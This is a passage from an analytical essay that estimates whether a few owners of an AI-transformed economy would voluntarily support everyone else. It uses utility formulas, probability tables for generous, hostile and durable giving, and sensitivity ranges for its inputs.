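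Alexander makes a more generous comparison. He calculates that people could stay as well off as they are now if they received 1% of wealth after hundredfold growth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. He notes that Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and he expects owners to give at least the lower share. But the 25% is compulsory, so it is weak evidence of what owners would do if nobody could tax them, and much of the 2% comes from people who are not rich.

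His use of wealth rather than income is helpful because a gift of property can keep producing income. If owners gave away 1% of all productive property once, and the recipients kept it, the recipients would receive about 1% of output every year without another gift. Billionaires give away 0.3% of their wealth a year, so they give away 1% in about three years. They could meet the target quickly if they gave shares to people who will need an income, but almost no philanthropy works like that today.

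### Do selfish wants run out?

Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* relies on even less generosity. He told well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a permanent underclass that they would be fine even if a few people captured everything. Dario Amodei has promised 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so, Alexander joked, the worst they could expect was a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He later admitted that he had got the tone wrong, but the joke rests on a serious claim that one moderately generous owner would be enough.

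The best theoretical support for this is that people gain less from each extra thing they buy for themselves. A second yacht adds less to its owner's life than the first, but the thousandth child she saves from hunger matters as much as any other. So as she gets richer, even a weak concern for others should take up a growing share of her spending.

Forethought accepts part of this argument but points out that some selfish wants have no limit and could absorb any amount of money. An owner might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000. She might want more copies of herself, more galaxies for her collection, more shrines in her honour, or bigger monuments than her rival has.

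A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let x be what an owner spends on her own comfort, y what she spends on helping others, and z what she spends on galaxies, which she never tires of. Her preferences are

U = ln x + b ln y + m z

where b is the weight she puts on helping and m is the value to her of one more dollar's worth of galaxies. The first dollars of x and y are worth more to her than galaxies, so she spends on those first. Each further dollar of comfort is worth 1/x to her and each further dollar of help is worth b/y. She stops adding to either when its value falls to m, so she never spends more than 1/m on comfort or b/m on helping.

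Suppose b is 0.05 and she stops adding to her own comfort at $10 billion a year. Her gifts then stop growing at $500 million a year, which is almost 5% of an income of $10.5 billion but only 0.05% of an income of $1 trillion. If her concern for strangers had no limit either, and she valued a dollar of help more than a dollar spent on galaxies, she would give away everything she didn't need for her own comfort. So two owners who behave the same way today could behave very differently once they are 100 times richer.

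Billionaires can already buy every ordinary comfort, yet they give away only about 6% of a normal return on their wealth. Forethought says this "weakly suggests" that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. "Weakly" seems right, because some billionaires may be holding back to keep control of their companies or to give when they die, and they know that governments feed most of the poor in rich countries. An owner who cared only about whether people got help would give more if nobody else was helping, but when Parliament cut poor relief in 1834, English charities didn't make up the difference.

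Long life could remove one of the main occasions for giving. If medicine kept an owner alive indefinitely, her will would never take effect, and she would have a reason to save for centuries of her own expenses.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most of the universe's resources will go to whatever is morally best, which is a harder question than whether everyone will be comfortable. They doubt that self-interest or abundance alone would bring that about. An owner could keep everyone housed and fed with 1% of her income and still fall far short of their standard by spending the other 99% on galaxies. They also note that some moral views would take few resources to satisfy. So their pessimism about reaching the best possible future is compatible with Alexander's optimism about living standards. The formula is more of a problem for Alexander, because it shows that an owner's gifts can stop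 growing at a level far too low to support everyone.

### One generous owner among twenty

Suppose 20 people own everything in equal parts, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to support everyone else. If each owner's willingness is independent of the others', the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If either all of them are willing or none are, the chance is 10%. The average number of willing owners is two in both cases, so we could not distinguish them with a survey that measured only the average.

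A lone giver would have to pay the whole cost. If her income is a twentieth of the world's output, she must give 20 times the share s. That is 20% of her income if output is 100 times today's. If output is only ten times today's, it is 200%, so she can't do it.

| Willing owners out of 20 | Chance of at least this many, if independent | Share of income each must give at 100 times today's output |
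|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 20% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 5% |

An owner willing to give 1% of her income may refuse to give 20%, so the 10% chance is probably too high for someone who must act alone. As a rough comparison, 11 of the 400 richest Americans, or just under 3%, had given away at least a fifth of their wealth by 2025. If 20 owners resembled that group and decided independently, the chance that at least one would give that much would be 43%, though she might prefer to fund a university rather than provide for others.

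Giving might set her back less against her rivals than it first seems. Suppose all 20 owners earn 30% a year and reinvest whatever they don't give away. In the first year, her fortune grows by 24% and theirs by 30%. But the bill stays at $120 trillion while her income rises, so within five years it takes only about 6% of her income. After ten years, her share of the world's wealth has fallen from 5% to about 4%. That loss is tolerable if her rivals leave her alone, but it could be fatal if they are arming against her and a small lead decides who wins.

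### What the other owners could block

An owner who doesn't care about other people may still let someone else look after them. Forethought expects large gains from trade between people with different values, because each can give up what matters little to them. For example, if most people didn't care how anyone treated conscious computer programs, the few who did could pay for better treatment. Similarly, a generous owner could buy farmland from an indifferent one, or pay for the right to send food across his territory. Trade gets harder if the indifferent owner wants the same land and energy for a project that could use unlimited amounts of both.

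Space might ease that conflict. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Alexander notes that the galaxy has 400 billion stars and the world has about 3,000 billionaires. He imagines each billionaire ruling a planet and competing for subjects by offering better living conditions. This would protect people only if they were free to leave and rulers wanted contented subjects. A ruler might instead want subjects because he enjoyed having people at his mercy, and even a kinder one might feed only those who shared his religion or politics.

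Hostile owners could do far more damage than indifferent ones. They could refuse passage, seize the land where the dependent people live, or attack the owner who supports them. Because she wants to protect those people, they could also threaten to harm them unless she hands over resources. Forethought gives a similar example in which Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. Forethought says it hasn't studied such threats closely, but thinks that even a small risk of somebody carrying them out could cancel much of the good that trade would do.

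Having more owners makes it more likely that at least one is generous, but also that at least one is hostile. If each of 20 independent owners has a 5% chance of being hostile, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. If a single owner can stop the rest from providing, adding more owners helps much less than the 88% suggests. If the owners voted on the rules instead, no single owner could block the rest, but a majority could still forbid something that only a few of them value.

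### How long support would last

People who depend on gifts need them every year. If an owner has a chance q of stopping her giving in any one year, the chance that she is still giving after n years is (1 − q)^n, so small differences in q compound over a century.

| Yearly chance of stopping | Still giving after 25 years | Still giving after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 88% | 61% |
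| 1% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 60% | 13% |

Nobody has measured q for this kind of promise. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits after six years, while English parishes paid poor relief for more than two centuries, as the law required. A voluntary promise probably belongs nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Two independent owners who could each pay the whole cost would improve the odds. If each had a 1% chance of stopping each year, there would be a 60% chance that at least one was still giving after a century.

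When owners die, the decision passes to their heirs. Katherine Lorenz, who leads the Giving Pledge's group for younger members of wealthy families, says many of them are urging their parents to give more and to do it sooner. Fore (2026), in *Philanthropy leader at the Giving Pledge says billionaire heirs are pushing*, also cites a Pew survey in which nearly a third of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought it immoral to be extremely rich, compared with 10% of those 65 and over. Heirs who press for faster giving stand to inherit less, so Lorenz's account is somewhat better evidence than an opinion poll. But she is describing people who joined a group about philanthropy, and she gives no figures for how much they themselves have given.

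The surveys of people born rich also weakly suggest that heirs are more generous, though some will resist a parent's promise, as Robert Carter's heirs did. A proper test would compare the giving rates of founders and their heirs at similar ages and levels of wealth, but no such comparison seems to exist. An heir who gives faster may also run out of money sooner, which is a problem if people need the money for next year's food but not if it pays for a vaccine that ends a disease.

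Inheritance can also divide a fortune among more owners. Alexander notes that if a tycoon and each of his descendants have four children, each grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune, and after five generations there are 1,024 heirs. Some would probably be generous, though each would have less to give. He doubts that dividing fortunes this way would reduce inequality much, because some families would keep theirs together. And if owners stopped dying, their fortunes might never pass to heirs.

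Forethought suggests that people with patient, unselfish values might gradually come to own more, because they save while others spend. But a selfish person who expects to live for a thousand years would save too. The most important decisions might also come long before differences in saving had much effect on who owns what.

An owner can make q much smaller by giving up the power to stop. Forethought thinks advanced AI might make unbreakable contracts possible. It also suggests that bargaining may work better before people become extremely rich, since by then their remaining wants may have no limit. That is a reason to transfer property early. If people already held shares with voting and property rights, they wouldn't need the owner to renew her generosity every year, though they would still need courts or machines to enforce those rights.

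### Putting a range on each input

It helps to estimate the amount of money separately from the chance that it comes and keeps coming. The amount is world output per person multiplied by the share of their return that owners give, the part that reaches people in need, and the part that would survive without constraints. World output per person is about $15,000 a year today and would be $1.5 million if output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same. At that level, with middle values of 6.5%, a quarter and a half for the three shares, each person would get about $12,000 a year, a little less than today's output per person.

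The half is a discount for evidence gathered while the rich still had outside reasons to give. In the earlier experiments, about half of the giving remained when people could avoid the charity collector or hide their choices from the experimenter. The true figure could be lower for donors who now get tax relief and public praise. It could also be higher, because an owner may care more about keeping people from starving than about funding a concert hall. Results from strictly anonymous experiments need no further discount for reputation, because that would count the same problem twice.

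Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Yearly sum per person, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output compared with today's | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | $1,200 to $122,000 |
| Share of return given | 1% | 6.5% | 12% | $1,900 to $22,500 |
| Part reaching people in need | 10% | 25% | 50% | $4,900 to $24,400 |
| Part surviving without constraints | 20% | 50% | 100% | $4,900 to $24,400 |

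Growth in output matters most by far, partly because we know so little about it that we have to give it a wide range. The rows aren't fully independent, since very fast growth could push the share of return down towards 1%.

An average of $12,000 could mean steady support from several owners, or a small chance of lavish support from all of them and a large chance of nothing. The second stage therefore estimates the chance that people receive enough. The example again has 20 owners and output 100 times today's. As middle values, we assume that each owner has a 10% chance of being willing to carry the cost alone, and that the owners are equally likely to be all alike or fully independent. The chance of at least one willing owner is 10% if they are all alike and 88% if they are independent, which averages to 49%. If there is also a 70% chance that nobody blocks the willing owner and a 0.5% chance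 each year that support stops, the chance that people are still receiving enough after a century is 0.49 × 0.70 × 0.61, or about 21%.

| Input | Low | High | Result, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each owner is willing | 3% | 30% | 10% to 28% |
| How alike the owners are | All alike | Independent | 4% to 37% |
| Chance that nobody blocks the giver | 40% | 95% | 12% to 28% |
| Yearly chance that support stops | 2% | 0.1% | 5% to 31% |

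These inputs are guesses, and readers can replace them with their own. Multiplying them assumes that the risks are independent, but a group of owners who are all selfish may also be more likely to block an outsider's help. The table can still show where better information would help. The result depends more on how alike the owners are than on how generous a typical owner is, yet researchers have mostly studied the typical rich person. The yearly chance that giving stops matters almost as much, and an owner could reduce it now by handing over shares that she can't take back.
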